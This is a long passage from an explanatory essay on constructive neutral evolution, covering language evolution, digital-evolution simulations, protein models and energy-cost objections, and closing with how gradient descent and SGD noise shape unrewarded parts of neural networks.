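Language depends on many brain systems that exist in other primates and evolved for other purposes. Selection could not improve how these systems worked together until they had begun to do so. Deacon suggests that relaxed selection could have started this by weakening inborn control over the voice, which would have let many systems affect it at once. As evidence, he notes that babies babble when calm, in almost any order of sounds, whereas laughter and crying occur in particular states of high arousal. He thinks selection then acted on the new connections between brain systems, over perhaps a million years or more in which people increasingly depended on symbols.

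In the discussion that the National Humanities Center published with the essay, the linguist Derek Bickerton accepted that relaxed selection was a good idea but objected that it could apply only to a trait that already existed. Finches could sing before anyone domesticated them, whereas the problem with language is to explain how the first symbols arose. Deacon answered that the first stone tools, about 2.4 million years ago, changed how our ancestors found food and lived together, and that only symbols could keep the new social arrangements stable. This explains why symbols would have been useful, but Bickerton replied that it did not explain how anyone came to use one.

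The linguist Tom Givón objected to inferring relaxed selection from complexity, arguing that many cells and organs are highly complex and plainly adaptive, and that recently evolved traits tend to be flexible anyway. Deacon replied that he had never denied the importance of selection, which sorts variants but doesn't generate them. The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen suggested that selection might have favoured the loosening of inborn control, which would produce more orderly complexity than the random loosening of connections by drift. Deacon's account partly meets this point because selection organises the result later, but the neutral part explains less of language's structure the more selection organises it.

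Ajit Varki, a biologist at the University of California, San Diego, came closest to describing a ratchet when he proposed that primates, and humans above all, have come to depend irreversibly on learned behaviour. Monkeys have lost some of the inborn behaviour needed for good mothering, apes more, and humans most. Learning would mask mutations that erode instinct, because they do little harm as long as the young learn from others. Selection then preserves the learning. This proposal includes the dependency that is missing in the finch, although Varki offered it as a suggestion, not a tested result.

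The apparent excess complexity of language is weak evidence for any of these views, because each side cites it as support. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* treats a grammar and vocabulary richer than survival requires as a sign of selection by mates. Deacon had rejected this because sexual selection usually makes the sexes differ, as with peacocks' tails, and men and women differ little in language. The reply is that both sexes found skilled speech attractive. Direct evidence for adaptation is scarce too. *Evolution of speech-specific cognitive adaptations* (de Boer, 2015) found no strong direct evidence that selection had shaped any mental trait for speech, though indirect evidence suggested it had.

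### What would count as evidence

No one has watched a behaviour go through the whole process. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit say that the ideal evidence would be direct observation, as in the experiment with the yeast enzyme Fcy1, or a genetic signature that only constructive neutral evolution could leave. Relaxed selection is not such a signature, because it has other causes too.

Burying beetles are probably the best candidates for testing whether constructive neutral evolution occurs in animal behaviour. Researchers would first need to find a species whose parents leave oral fluid on the carcass but whose larvae don't need it, which would support the idea that the fluid appeared before larvae came to depend on it. They could then look for a mutation that harms larvae without the fluid and measure whether larvae with the mutation do as well as normal ones when the fluid is present. If the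 fluid completely masks the harm, the mutation's frequency should drift in populations with parental care, rising in some and falling in others. A steady rise in all of them would suggest that the mutation saves the larvae energy or some other resource. Finally, researchers would have to show that new mutations more often increase the need for care than reduce it.

Drift would be slow to observe in the beetles, which need about six weeks per generation in the laboratory. With 50 breeding pairs, a neutral mutation that reached fixation would take about 400 generations, or nearly 50 years. Fixation would be faster in smaller populations, but inbreeding would soon threaten them, as it did the families that Pascoal and colleagues bred from brothers and sisters. Starting with a mutation that is already common would save some time.

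## Evolving computer programs

A neutral mutation could take decades to spread through a laboratory population of beetles. A computer can simulate hundreds of thousands of generations and keep every ancestor. Researchers can then rerun any ancestor to measure its fitness and find out whether each change that spread was beneficial, neutral or harmful. They can also switch selection off or repeat the same history a hundred times. But the results depend on the rules they write, so a simulation can show what mutation, drift and selection can do, not what happened in any real lineage.

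### Slightly harmful insertions in small populations

In *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, LaBar and Adami (2016) used Avida, a system in which short programs copy themselves and compete for processor time. Copying errors change, insert or delete instructions. If a program performs one of nine logical operations, its offspring get more processor time and so copy themselves faster.

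The ancestor had 15 instructions, just enough to copy itself. LaBar and Adami evolved 100 populations each of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 programs for 250,000 generations, and later added populations of 20 to 90. Programs grew most in populations of 10 and 10,000, reaching median lengths of 35 and 36 instructions, and least in populations of about 50. Programs in populations of 10 evolved a median of four logical operations, compared with one in populations of 1,000 and 10,000 and zero in all the others.

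Ancestry records show that small and large populations reached these lengths differently. In populations of fewer than 100, many of the insertions that spread were slightly harmful, which LaBar and Adami defined as reducing fitness by less than one divided by the population size. In the largest populations, usually only beneficial insertions spread.

In a population of ten, this definition includes insertions that reduce fitness by up to 10%, so "slightly harmful" is looser here than "effectively neutral". LaBar and Adami estimate that about 80% of insertions in such short programs are lethal and that the rest reduce fitness by 10–90%. By the standard formula for populations in which each newborn replaces one individual at random, a mutation that reduces fitness by 20% has about a 3% chance of taking over a population of ten, compared with 10% for a neutral one. In a population of 100, that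 chance falls to about 5 in 100 billion. Insertions in *E. coli* reduce fitness by only 1–3%, so drift could have the same effect in much larger populations of real organisms.

Longer programs had more room for new operations, but they also underwent more mutations each time they copied themselves. To separate these effects, LaBar and Adami held the number of mutations per program constant. Populations of ten then evolved a median of two operations instead of four, which was still more than populations of any other size had evolved.

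The long programs also raised the risk of extinction. Of the 100 original populations of ten programs, 47 died out after harmful mutations accumulated until no offspring could reproduce, so the medians for that size describe only the surviving populations.

When deletions were nine times as common as insertions, the small populations lost their advantage. This supports Stoltzfus's emphasis on the supply of mutations. Drift let harmful insertions spread, but it made programs grow only if insertions arose often enough. Many bacteria also have a bias towards deletions. *Evolution of Genome Size in Asexual Digital Organisms* notes that Avida's programs evolve most like bacteria and viruses, since they reproduce asexually and have no transposons.

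Some of the inserted material made new operations possible, and selection then strongly favoured those operations. This resembles exaptation more than the growth of a dependency. The experiment did not test whether an existing function came to need more parts.

### Many genes where one would do

In *The complexity ratchet* (Liard, Parsons and colleagues, 2020), simulated organisms became more complex than their environment required. The simulation, Aevol, gives each organism a two-stranded genome with signals that mark the start and end of genes. Mutations can change single letters or duplicate, delete or move long stretches. Each gene's protein is represented by a triangle on a line, with its own position, width and height. An organism's triangles add up to a shape, and the organism's fitness depends on how closely that shape matches a target.

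The target in this experiment was itself a triangle, so one sufficiently precise gene could match it. Liard and colleagues evolved 300 populations of 1,024 organisms for 270,000 generations, at three mutation rates. They classed an organism as simple if all its working proteins had the same position and width, and as complex otherwise. By generation 250,000, 229 of the 300 lineages were complex. The simple lineages averaged a fitness of 0.99 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.42 for the complex ones. The same four researchers had reported the main result in a 2018 conference paper, also called *The Complexity Ratchet*.

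Nearly all the lineages started out simple, and most became complex within 10,000 generations. After that they seldom changed. Of the 236 that were complex at generation 10,000, 228 were still complex at generation 250,000, and 63 of the 64 simple ones were still simple.

Liard and colleagues attribute this to epistasis. Suppose an organism's first triangle lies slightly to the left of the target. Mutations could move the triangle, or a duplicated gene could supply another that fills part of the gap. The gap is not itself a triangle, so no single gene can fill it exactly, but several genes can each fill part of it. Moving the first triangle onto the target would then make the total worse, because the other genes compensate for its original position. At that point, adding another gene is often the only change that helps.

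In another set of 100 populations, the researchers prevented duplications and other large rearrangements and raised the rate of small mutations to compensate. Ninety-eight lineages ended up simple, compared with 25 of 100 in the matching original runs. When the researchers switched selection off, complex organisms disappeared within 10,000 generations, because mutations destroyed the signals that mark genes and selection no longer preserved them. Selection was therefore necessary both to build and to maintain the complexity.

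The fitness of the complex lineages kept rising as they added parts, so this is not constructive neutral evolution. Lock-in can follow from steps that are each beneficial when they spread, and it can leave a lineage far worse off than one that took a different path early. A needlessly complicated system that is hard to simplify therefore does not necessarily have a neutral origin. Liard and colleagues had not yet classified every mutation in these lineages, so some of the steps may have been neutral.

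The researchers continued the evolved populations for 100,000 generations at mutation rates 10 to 1,000 times higher, and some lineages that had been stuck with the complex solution switched to the simple one. Of 463 runs that began with complex organisms, 156 became simple, 144 of them at the highest rate. Organisms with long genomes can't survive so many mutations, so lineages had to lose genes even when this reduced fitness at first. Losing genes made the simple solution reachable again. The lineages that switched gained an average of 0.69 in fitness.

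### Code that does nothing

Engineers also evolve programs to solve practical problems, a method called genetic programming. The computer scores each program on a task, keeps the better ones and makes new programs from them, often by crossover, which swaps a branch of one program with a branch of another. The programs tend to grow much longer without getting correspondingly better, a problem known as bloat. Much of the added code is inactive. In the expression *x* + 0 × (…), for example, nothing inside the brackets can affect the result.

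One explanation is that inactive code protects working code from damage. Suppose a program has 20 working operations, and any swap that cuts into them ruins the offspring. If the program also has 20 inactive operations, about half of all swaps are harmless. If it has 180, about 90% are. The two programs get the same score, but the longer one produces 1.8 times as many working offspring, so selection favours it.

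Researchers have proposed several other causes, which can operate together.

| Proposed cause | Why programs get longer | Is the growth neutral? |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Longer programs produce more working offspring | No, selection favours length through its effect on offspring |
| Crossover bias | Swapping branches creates many tiny programs that can't do the task, and selection discards them | No, selection removes the shortest programs |
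| Hitchhiking | Inactive code spreads along with useful code attached to it | The code itself is neutral, but selection spreads it |
| Removal bias | A harmless swap can remove only inactive code, but can insert a branch of any size | Yes |
| More long solutions | For any given score, there are many more long programs than short ones | Yes |

Removal bias and the greater number of long solutions, as explanations for program growth, closely resemble Stoltzfus's argument. If a program has ten inactive operations, a harmless swap can remove at most ten but might insert 50. Both versions score the same, yet the program tends to grow. Selection still matters because it discards programs whose working code is damaged.

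Operator equalisation, a method inspired by the crossover-bias theory, controls how many programs of each length the population contains and almost eliminates bloat. This result fits the theory, but controlling length would limit bloat whatever its cause.

Bloat differs from constructive neutral evolution because an engineer can delete the inactive code and the program will work as before. By Stoltzfus's test, inactive code would count as complexity only if the working code came to rely on it.

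*Robustness and complexity* (Frank, 2023) describes how protection can lead to such reliance, because parts decay once something else corrects their failures. Frank found these steps hard to trace in biology and took the clearest example from data storage. Once engineers could spread data across several disks, with enough duplication to survive a failure, they could use cheaper and less reliable disks, which made the duplication essential. They chose those disks to save money, so this example is closer to adaptation than to drift. Parts of living things may also decay because worse ones take fewer resources to make.

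### A neutral ratchet in a simulated game

In 2012 Stoltzfus described constructive neutral evolution as a scheme for producing neutral models, and remarked that researchers had largely ignored these models except for gene duplication. Such models need to distinguish two processes. A system may accumulate parts because most of the arrangements that work have many parts, as in Stoltzfus's calculation for RNA editing. Alternatively, something may prevent the system from losing parts it has gained, so that it ends up with more parts than we would expect from counting the working arrangements.

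*Neutrally Evolving Interlocking Complexity in the Quandary Den* (Walsh, 2026) used a game to test for the second process. Each gene specifies the moves and attacks of one character on a grid, and the characters must work as a team to defeat a fixed set of opponents. Walsh evolved a single gene until it reached the highest possible score. From then on, each generation had a 1% chance of gaining a gene and, independently, a 1% chance of losing one. When selection was on, the simulation discarded any offspring with a lower score. Walsh ran 64 trials under each of 24 sets of rules.

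The number of genes rose even without selection. It could not fall below one, so chance alone tended to raise it, and with these odds it would average about eight after 4,096 generations. Complexity didn't collapse as it had in Aevol, because in Walsh's game a gene counts as a gene however much it mutates.

Under most sets of rules, selection led to fewer genes than chance alone, and under a few it led to more. Walsh estimated how many genes to expect if evolution drifted at random among working teams by generating 65,536 random teams of each size and counting how many succeeded. Evolved teams were larger than predicted when characters could hit their teammates, all started from the same square, and new genes began as duplicates. Very few random teams succeeded when characters could attack only neighbouring squares, so for those rules Walsh compared teams that reached half the maximum score.

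In these cases the dependency developed much as the neutral theory describes. The game ends when the opponents are beaten, and an extra character may end it sooner, before the other characters take their later actions. Mutations that would make those characters hit each other late in the game then do no harm, so selection doesn't remove them. If the extra character disappears, the game goes on longer and the attacks happen. In some teams, losing one character lowered the score by more than the maximum score.

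Duplication helps explain why the process went so far. Selection has already prevented the original character from harming its teammates, and a copy follows the same path, so adding the copy is always safe. Removing a character becomes harder as hidden attacks accumulate. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit cite earlier modelling work for the more general claim that systems tolerate additions better than removals.

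Walsh's simulation had a population of one, and any loss of score was fatal, so every change that survived was neutral by design and spread at once. The simulation therefore can't be used to test whether the ratchet would work when masking is imperfect or when many variants compete. Mutations also damaged larger teams more easily, and Walsh had to restart some trials that could not produce any offspring with the full score. Walsh notes that this may have hidden more extreme results.

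### Models based on real proteins

In *Mutational biases favor complexity increases in protein interaction networks after gene duplication*, Cisneros, Nielly-Thibault and colleagues (2024) modelled a protein that pairs with itself and whose gene has just duplicated. At first, half of the pairs contain one protein from each gene copy, like those of the yeast enzyme Fcy1. Using the structures of 104 real proteins, they estimated how every possible amino acid change would affect folding and pairing. They then simulated evolution until 200 mutations had spread, with selection acting only on the total activity of all the pairs.

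For 66 of the 104 proteins, mixed pairs made up more than 70% of the total by the end, so the cell relied mainly on a form that needs both genes. Identical pairs passed 70% for only one protein, and neither type did for the other 37. A mutation occurs twice in an identical pair but only once in a mixed pair, so it usually does more damage to the identical pair. The outcome depended on small, consistent differences in the mutations available to each protein, and the doubled damage was not enough by itself to favour mixed pairs.

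The trend weakened when mutations could also change how much of each protein the cell made, and it could reverse if mixed and identical pairs differed in activity. It was also weaker among the 37 proteins with the most reliable structures. The model assumes that the range of possible mutational effects stays the same as the protein evolves, which may not be true.

Schmelkin, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution*, challenge the idea that neutral changes within a protein become locked in because later changes make it harmful to restore the earlier amino acid. The earlier simulations that suggested this scored each sequence by how well its amino acids fitted together, based on thousands of related proteins. Schmelkin and colleagues found that the simulated proteins soon had scores outside the range seen in the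 same protein across different vertebrates, sometimes after only three changes.

They then repeated the simulations for a large family of receptor proteins and rejected any change that took a protein's score outside its natural range. In one protein, about 52 of 268 amino acids changed. Across the family, about 98% of single reversals kept the score within the range, so the proteins showed little entrenchment. Schmelkin and colleagues conclude that strong entrenchment in nature is probably a sign of non-neutral evolution, which could include adaptation.

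Their result depends on how well the range of scores identifies neutral changes, since that range determines which changes can accumulate and whether a reversal counts as harmful. The simulations also model each protein alone, without a partner that could mask damage. They are evidence against entrenchment within a single protein, but they don't test dependencies between proteins, such as Rubisco's need for its small subunit.

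## How much complexity the ratchet explains

Experiments and simulations have shown that a system can come to need more parts without working any better, but they have not shown how much of the complexity of living things arose this way. Dave Speijer, who proposed in 2006 that RNA editing protects trypanosomes from losing unused genes, doubts that constructive neutral evolution explains much of that complexity.

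### Speijer's objections

The argument began when Lukeš, Leander and Keeling suggested, in *Cascades of convergent evolution* (2009), that two distantly related groups of single-celled organisms had independently evolved similar peculiarities, including RNA editing in mitochondria, possibly by neutral steps. Speijer objected in a letter to the journal that the neutral account needs drift, that it treats a burdensome process as if it were no burden, and that its ratchet makes reversal impossible.

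Keeling and colleagues answered in *Reply to Speijer* that every account of editing needs drift, unless selection favoured each of the thousands of changes separately. They also said that a ratchet makes a system likely to persist but doesn't rule out its loss. Stoltzfus later described how a ciliate could undo extensive scrambling in one step, if the ordered version of a gene got from the macronucleus back into the micronucleus.

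Speijer argued in a longer critique (2011) that, among other things, the theory merely redescribes neutral drift. Doolittle, Lukeš and colleagues (2011) replied in *Comment on "Does constructive neutral evolution play an important role..."* by restating that the masking comes before the damage.

Most neutral mutations that spread by drift leave a cell needing the same parts as before, so drift alone doesn't create dependencies. Constructive neutral evolution concerns the few whose effects another component masks. Lukeš and colleagues add that the process isn't just a consequence of small populations.

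Speijer also argued that cells keep complex machines because they are useful. In one sense nobody disputes this, since an animal cell that lost its spliceosome would die, but a machine's usefulness now doesn't show how it arose.

Doolittle and colleagues accuse Speijer of confusing benefits to individuals with benefits to species, and give introns as an example. An added intron may slightly harm its carrier, so selection within a population would not favour it. But over millions of years, species with many introns might split into new species more often, or die out less often, because introns let cells reshuffle pieces of genes or make several proteins from one gene. Intron-rich species would then become more common, even though no intron had spread because it was useful.

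This answers Speijer on how introns first spread, but it is also a concession, because if selection among species has multiplied the lineages with complicated genes, the ratchet alone doesn't explain why so much of life is complicated today. Species-level benefits are hard to test, and the reply presents introns only as a possible case.

### What an extra part costs

Keeling and colleagues answered the objection about energy use by saying there was no evidence that the genomes of complex cells are so sensitive to it. Michael Lynch and colleagues have since quantified the problem. They reason that a cell has to gather more energy to build an extra part, so it takes slightly longer to divide. The proportional delay is roughly the part's disadvantage, *s*, and selection can remove the part only if *s* is larger than about one divided by the effective population size.

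Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022), in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, apply this to a single extra letter of DNA that the cell never copies into RNA. Cells pay for their work with a molecule called ATP. One letter costs about 100 ATP, and building a bacterium the size of *E. coli* costs about 10 billion, so

*s* ≈ 100 / 10¹⁰ = 10⁻⁸

With an effective population size of 100 million, one letter is right at the limit of what selection can remove. A typical cell of a multicellular organism takes about a thousand times as much energy to build, which lowers *s* to 10⁻¹¹ per letter. If the effective population size is a million, selection can remove only disadvantages of about 10⁻⁶ or more, which takes some 100,000 useless letters. Lynch and colleagues say "more than 10 kb", or 10,000 letters, which is a looser bound than their figures give. Either way, animals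 and plants can accumulate long stretches of useless DNA that bacteria can't.

Working genes use much more energy, mainly because the cell makes protein from them. Schavemaker and Lynch (2025), in *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits*, cite an estimate that a second copy of the median yeast gene uses about 0.005% of the cell's energy budget. Even that small share is enough for selection to act against the duplication of any gene in yeast, and the same holds for *E. coli*. In the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the plant *Arabidopsis*, however, many genes could duplicate without selection acting against it.

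Price and Arkin (2016), in *A Theoretical Lower Bound for Selection on the Expression Levels of Proteins*, reached a similar conclusion for microbes by a different method. They calculated that doubling or halving a protein's amount from its optimum lowers fitness by at least a fifth of that protein's share of the cell's total protein. Most microbial proteins make up more than five parts per million of that total, so the loss exceeds one in a million. Price and Arkin expect selection to oppose most gene duplications in microbes, but not small changes in how much protein a gene makes.

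These figures are a serious problem for the version of the theory in which a spare gene copy provides the excess capacity. The clearest evidence that two broken copies can come to need each other is from yeast, but new duplicates in yeast are seldom neutral. Those that spread probably did so because the extra protein was useful at the time, or because they lay close to a beneficial mutation. The losses that followed could still have been neutral, though some may have been beneficial, since a mutation that reduces the output of a redundant copy saves energy.

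The objection mostly does not apply to accidental binding. The cell already makes CYT-18 for another purpose, so it uses no extra resources when the protein also binds an intron. The objection therefore applies more to parts a cell has to add than to parts it already has and comes to use in a second way.

The energy figures are also lower bounds on the burden to the cell. Schavemaker and Lynch describe an experiment in which *E. coli* made lactose-digesting proteins with no lactose present. The bacteria slowed down by more than the proportional model predicted, perhaps because the surplus proteins occupied chaperones or interfered with other molecules. However, Lukeš and colleagues point out that the editing machinery still runs in mutant trypanosomes that have lost all their mitochondrial DNA and so have nothing to edit. Either the waste is small or these mutants have not had time to lose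 the machinery.

### Whether neutrality should be the default

Koonin (2016), in *Splendor and misery of adaptation, or the importance of neutral null*, argues that the null hypothesis for a complicated feature, the one that stands until evidence rejects it, should be that the feature survived by chance because it was never harmful enough for selection to remove. He calls it a fallacy to begin, as biologists usually do, by asking what a feature is for.

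Palazzo and Kejiou (2022), in *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology*, use the ENCODE project to show why the choice of null hypothesis matters. ENCODE, which mapped biochemical activity across the human genome, announced that at least 80% of the genome had some function, but selection appears to preserve less than 10% of it. Enzymes and binding proteins are imprecise, and modern instruments can detect RNA molecules present at less than one copy per thousand cells, so activity turns up almost everywhere whether or not it does anything. Palazzo and Kejiou want a null hypothesis that allows for this imprecision, for biases in mutation, and for quality-control systems that make many small defects harmless at once. Like presuppression, these systems also allow more defects to accumulate.

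Treating neutrality as the default guards against inventing functions, but failing to reject it doesn't show that it is true. A growth experiment might detect fitness differences as small as one in a thousand, but in a species with an effective population size of ten million, selection responds to differences about ten thousand times smaller. A feature could therefore appear neutral in every laboratory test even though it spread entirely through selection.

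A null hypothesis also needs to make predictions precise enough to be proved wrong. The neutral theory of DNA change does this by predicting how fast harmless differences should accumulate, although a review by de Jong, van Oosterhout and colleagues finds that even there the coexistence of different versions of the theory has hampered the debate. Constructive neutral evolution has no comparable formula for how many dependencies a lineage should have gained. And where a part is already known to reduce fitness too much to be neutral, as with spare genes in yeast, neutrality is a poor starting assumption. It seems more sensible to withhold claims of adaptation until there is evidence for them, and to treat the ratchet as one candidate explanation that also needs evidence.

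### Telling the accounts apart

Researchers have four main kinds of evidence to work with, and each leaves a way out for the adaptive account.

| Evidence for a neutral origin | Why it isn't conclusive |
|---|---|
| A rebuilt ancestor with fewer parts works as well as its descendant | The added part may have brought a benefit too small to measure, or one that appears only in untested conditions |
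| A living relative does the same job with fewer parts | The relative may live in less demanding conditions, or may have lost parts that its ancestors had |
| The masking component was present before the damage | It may have spread because it was useful |
| The component that became dependent shows relaxed selection | Small populations and disuse can produce the same pattern |

Comparisons between related species work best for recent changes found in only a few of them, because less has happened since to obscure those changes. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues give the example of marsupials, whose mitochondria edit a single position in one transfer RNA. Because this change is small and limited to one group, biologists can infer what the ancestor was like and ask whether marsupials gained anything from it. In a system as old as the spliceosome, later selection has probably altered whatever the neutral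 steps produced.

To look for relaxed selection, biologists divide the rate at which protein-changing mutations have accumulated in a gene by the rate for mutations that leave the protein unchanged, after allowing for how often each kind arises. A ratio far below one means that purifying selection has removed most changes to the protein, and a ratio near one means that it has removed few. If B masks damage to A, the ratio should rise towards one in the parts of A that B compensates for but stay low in the rest of A, which the cell still needs. An average over the whole gene could easily miss this rise, and so could a comparison that covers a long period after the dependency formed.

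No single row of the table would convince a determined sceptic, but each row has a different weakness. If a rebuilt ancestor worked as well as its descendant, and independent evidence showed that the masking came first, the adaptive explanation would depend on a benefit that nobody has found.

### Other neutral explanations

In 2010, the biologist Daniel McShea and Robert Brandon proposed another way, besides the ratchet, that complexity could rise without selection favouring it. They called it the zero-force evolutionary law. Copying is never perfect, so the parts of a system, like the members of a population, tend to become more different from one another unless something prevents it. McShea and Brandon count this growing difference as complexity, so by their definition complexity rises by default, with no force needed to drive it.

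When two identical copies of a gene pick up different harmless mutations, the genome becomes more complex by McShea and Brandon's measure, because it now has two kinds of part instead of one. Stoltzfus's test would show no increase, because the cell could still lose either copy without harm. The ratchet adds complexity only once the cell needs both copies. If selection then stopped, the copies would keep diverging under McShea and Brandon's proposal, but under Stoltzfus's the cell's dependence on both would disappear, because it would no longer need the job they do.

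McShea and Brandon compare evolution to a tinkerer whose assistant keeps attaching useless parts to a machine. The tinkerer removes most of them and ignores the harmless ones. Brunet and Doolittle, who have extended constructive neutral evolution beyond molecules, add that some of the harmless parts may become necessary, and then the tinkerer can't remove them.

Neutral change can also make things simpler, which biologists call reductive evolution. The logic is the same, except that the common mutations are losses that nothing masks or preserves. *Bacillus* and its relatives can form spores, dormant cells that survive drought and heat. When a lineage lives for long enough without needing spores, selection stops preserving the many genes involved. According to *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation*, models predict that random mutations could then destroy the ability within about 100 million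 generations. Selection could remove it faster by favouring deletions that save energy. Neutral decay should leave broken remnants of the genes, while selection for saving energy should tend to delete them entirely.

### Cells, organisms and communities

Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues note that Brunet and Doolittle apply the ratchet to networks of proteins, the origin of complex cells and communities of microbes. In this broader version, dependence necessarily grows, but the number of parts may not. The ancestors of mitochondria were free-living bacteria that began living inside another cell. Host and bacterium then each lost abilities that the other could supply, until neither could live alone. Together, they may have had more parts at the start than the resulting cell did.

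The same can happen when single cells form a body. If cells stay together for any reason, even chance, some may lose the ability to reproduce on their own. Selection would then keep the body together by removing mutants that fall apart, even if living together brought no advantage at first.

Microbes in a community often leak useful substances that their neighbours absorb. A neighbour that gets enough of a nutrient this way can lose the genes for making it, and it then can't live alone. The usual explanation, the Black Queen hypothesis, is that selection favours the loss because it saves resources. Brunet and Doolittle propose a neutral counterpart, the Gray Queen hypothesis, in which the genes decay simply because selection no longer preserves them.

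Lynch's figures favour the Black Queen hypothesis over the neutral version in most bacteria. At 10⁻⁸ of the cell's budget per letter, deleting a gene of 1,000 letters saves at least one part in 100,000. That is a thousand times the smallest advantage selection can act on in a population of 100 million. Brunet and Doolittle expect the best candidates for the neutral version in small populations, such as those of bacteria that live inside insects.

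Brunet and Doolittle also describe dependencies that serve no useful function. The nematode gene *pha-1* counteracts a poison made by another gene, *sup-35*. Embryos without *pha-1* die, so biologists long thought the worm needed it to build its throat, but embryos that lack both genes develop normally. Removing one gene at a time would never have revealed this. They suggest that neutral steps could produce similar pairs, in which one component becomes harmful while another happens to keep it in check.

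Even the theory's supporters say it will be very difficult to work out whether neutral steps or selection contributed more to any particular system, and harder still for the complexity of organisms as a whole. They also accept that selection builds complexity in many ways. Lukeš and colleagues list several, including the gradual improvement of organs such as the eye, defences against parasites, and competition for mates.

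### The old job with more parts

In the standard cases, the more complex system does the same job as its simpler ancestor. Trypanosomes edit their RNA messages to make ordinary mitochondrial proteins, and the three-protein ring in fungi pumps protons, as the two-protein ring did. This follows from the mechanism, since a masked mutation spreads by drift only if the system works about as well with it as without it. Even after a hundred such steps, the system does its original job about as well as before, but needs more parts.

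A neutral change can create a new ability as a side effect, but any particular new ability is unlikely to arise this way. New dependencies are likely because a protein can lose its independence in a great many ways, whereas few arrangements of parts do something new and useful. Suppose an ability needs ten particular changes, none of which affects fitness until all ten are present, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of being present at any given time. The chance of finding all ten together is about one in ten trillion. The odds improve greatly if half the changes produce a weak version of the ability that already improves fitness, but then selection is helping to build the ability.

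A new function therefore needs either exaptation or selection that improves it step by step. Haemoglobin, whose subunits may have paired before pairing was useful, probably needed both. The same limit would apply to any non-biological system that changes this way. The ratchet could explain why the system needs so many parts to do something it could already do, or why nobody can now remove one of them. It could supply material for a new ability, but it gives no reason to expect that the material will combine to produce that ability.

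## What neural network training does with parts that reward does not pay for

Constructive neutral evolution starts with random mutations, many of which bring no benefit. Neural network training has no direct counterpart to random mutation, so a part that brings no reward must get into a network in some other way.

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines signals from the layer before it, multiplying them by adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of weights. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. Gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

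new *w* = *w* − *η* × (slope of the loss with respect to *w*)

Here *w* is one weight and *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The gradient is the full list of slopes.

Developers usually train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step.

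Gradient descent doesn't change a weight that has no effect on the loss, because the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is zero. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by *a* and the next layer multiplies the result by *b*. While *b* is zero, *a* has no effect, so it doesn't change. Gradient descent moves *b* away from zero only if using the neuron's current output would reduce the loss. A mutation, by contrast, can alter a gene whether or not the change matters.

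Networks have excess capacity because they start with random weights, usually far more than the task needs. Parts that bring no reward can arise from noise in the updates, as by-products of changes that increased reward, or as leftovers from pretraining.

### Noise with a direction

Calculating the loss on all the training data at every step would be slow, so most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples. The estimates vary from batch to batch because the slopes differ between examples. Genetic drift can change useless parts at random, but this noise doesn't move a weight that affects no example, because its slope is zero in every batch. The noise can move a weight that helps on some examples and hurts on others, even if the effects cancel on average.

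Noise can also push training in a consistent direction. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied training in which fresh random errors are added to the labels (the correct answers) at every step. They proved that a network stays at a solution with no training error only if that solution also minimises the average squared slope of the network's output with respect to its weights, compared with the zero-error solutions nearby. This quantity measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move, and solutions where it is low are called flat.

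A network with only two weights shows why. Its output is *a* × *b* and the correct output is 1, so 1 × 1 and 4 × 0.25 both have zero loss. If the loss is half the squared error and the output misses its noisy target by *r*, gradient descent changes *a* by −*ηrb* and *b* by −*ηra*. Squaring the new weights and subtracting gives

new (*a*² − *b*²) = old (*a*² − *b*²) × (1 − *η*²*r*²)

The misses are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so their direct effects on the output tend to cancel. But *r*² is never negative, so every miss brings *a*² and *b*² closer together, and 4 × 0.25 gradually turns into 1 × 1. That solution is the flattest, because sharpness is measured here by *a*² + *b*², which falls from about 16 to 2. With misses of about 0.5, the difference between the squares halves about every 280 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and about every 28,000 steps at a learning rate of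 0.01. Without noise, *r* is zero once the loss is zero, so the weights stay at the first solution they reach.

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise and confirmed that the movement takes on the order of 1/*η*² steps. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) proved that training with noisy labels approaches a point that balances the loss against a penalty on sharpness. The strength of the penalty is proportional to the learning rate and to the variance of the label noise, and inversely proportional to the batch size. Damian and colleagues also note that ordinary SGD without label noise does not move away from a poor solution with zero loss if it starts there. This may matter little for language models, since no model can predict text perfectly. Blanc and colleagues suggest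 that data too hard to fit exactly could have a similar effect to noisy labels.

### Whether noise adds parts or removes them

These early results suggest that noise works against added parts. Li and colleagues analysed a problem in which only *κ* of *d* possible inputs matter. Label noise shrinks the weights on the irrelevant inputs, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to *κ* ln *d*. Without the noise, gradient descent from a large starting point needs at least on the order of *d* examples. If ten inputs out of 10,000 matter, *κ* ln *d* is about 92.

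Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, found that the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can eliminate whole neurons. The noise in a small weight is often proportional to the weight itself. Suppose it multiplies the weight by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average doesn't change, but one increase and one decrease leave the weight at 0.75 of its original size, so a typical weight shrinks towards zero. Once all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are zero, SGD can't revive it. A neuron can be lost this way even if it would have lowered the loss.

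Two neurons can also converge on the same weights, after which they stay identical. Chen and colleagues trained two image-recognition networks and found large groups of nearly identical neurons. Higher learning rates typically left fewer independent neurons. A single neuron with larger outgoing weights could replace each group, so these networks were simpler than they looked. Yet two identical neurons both count as necessary under Stoltzfus's test, because deleting either would halve the signal they supply.

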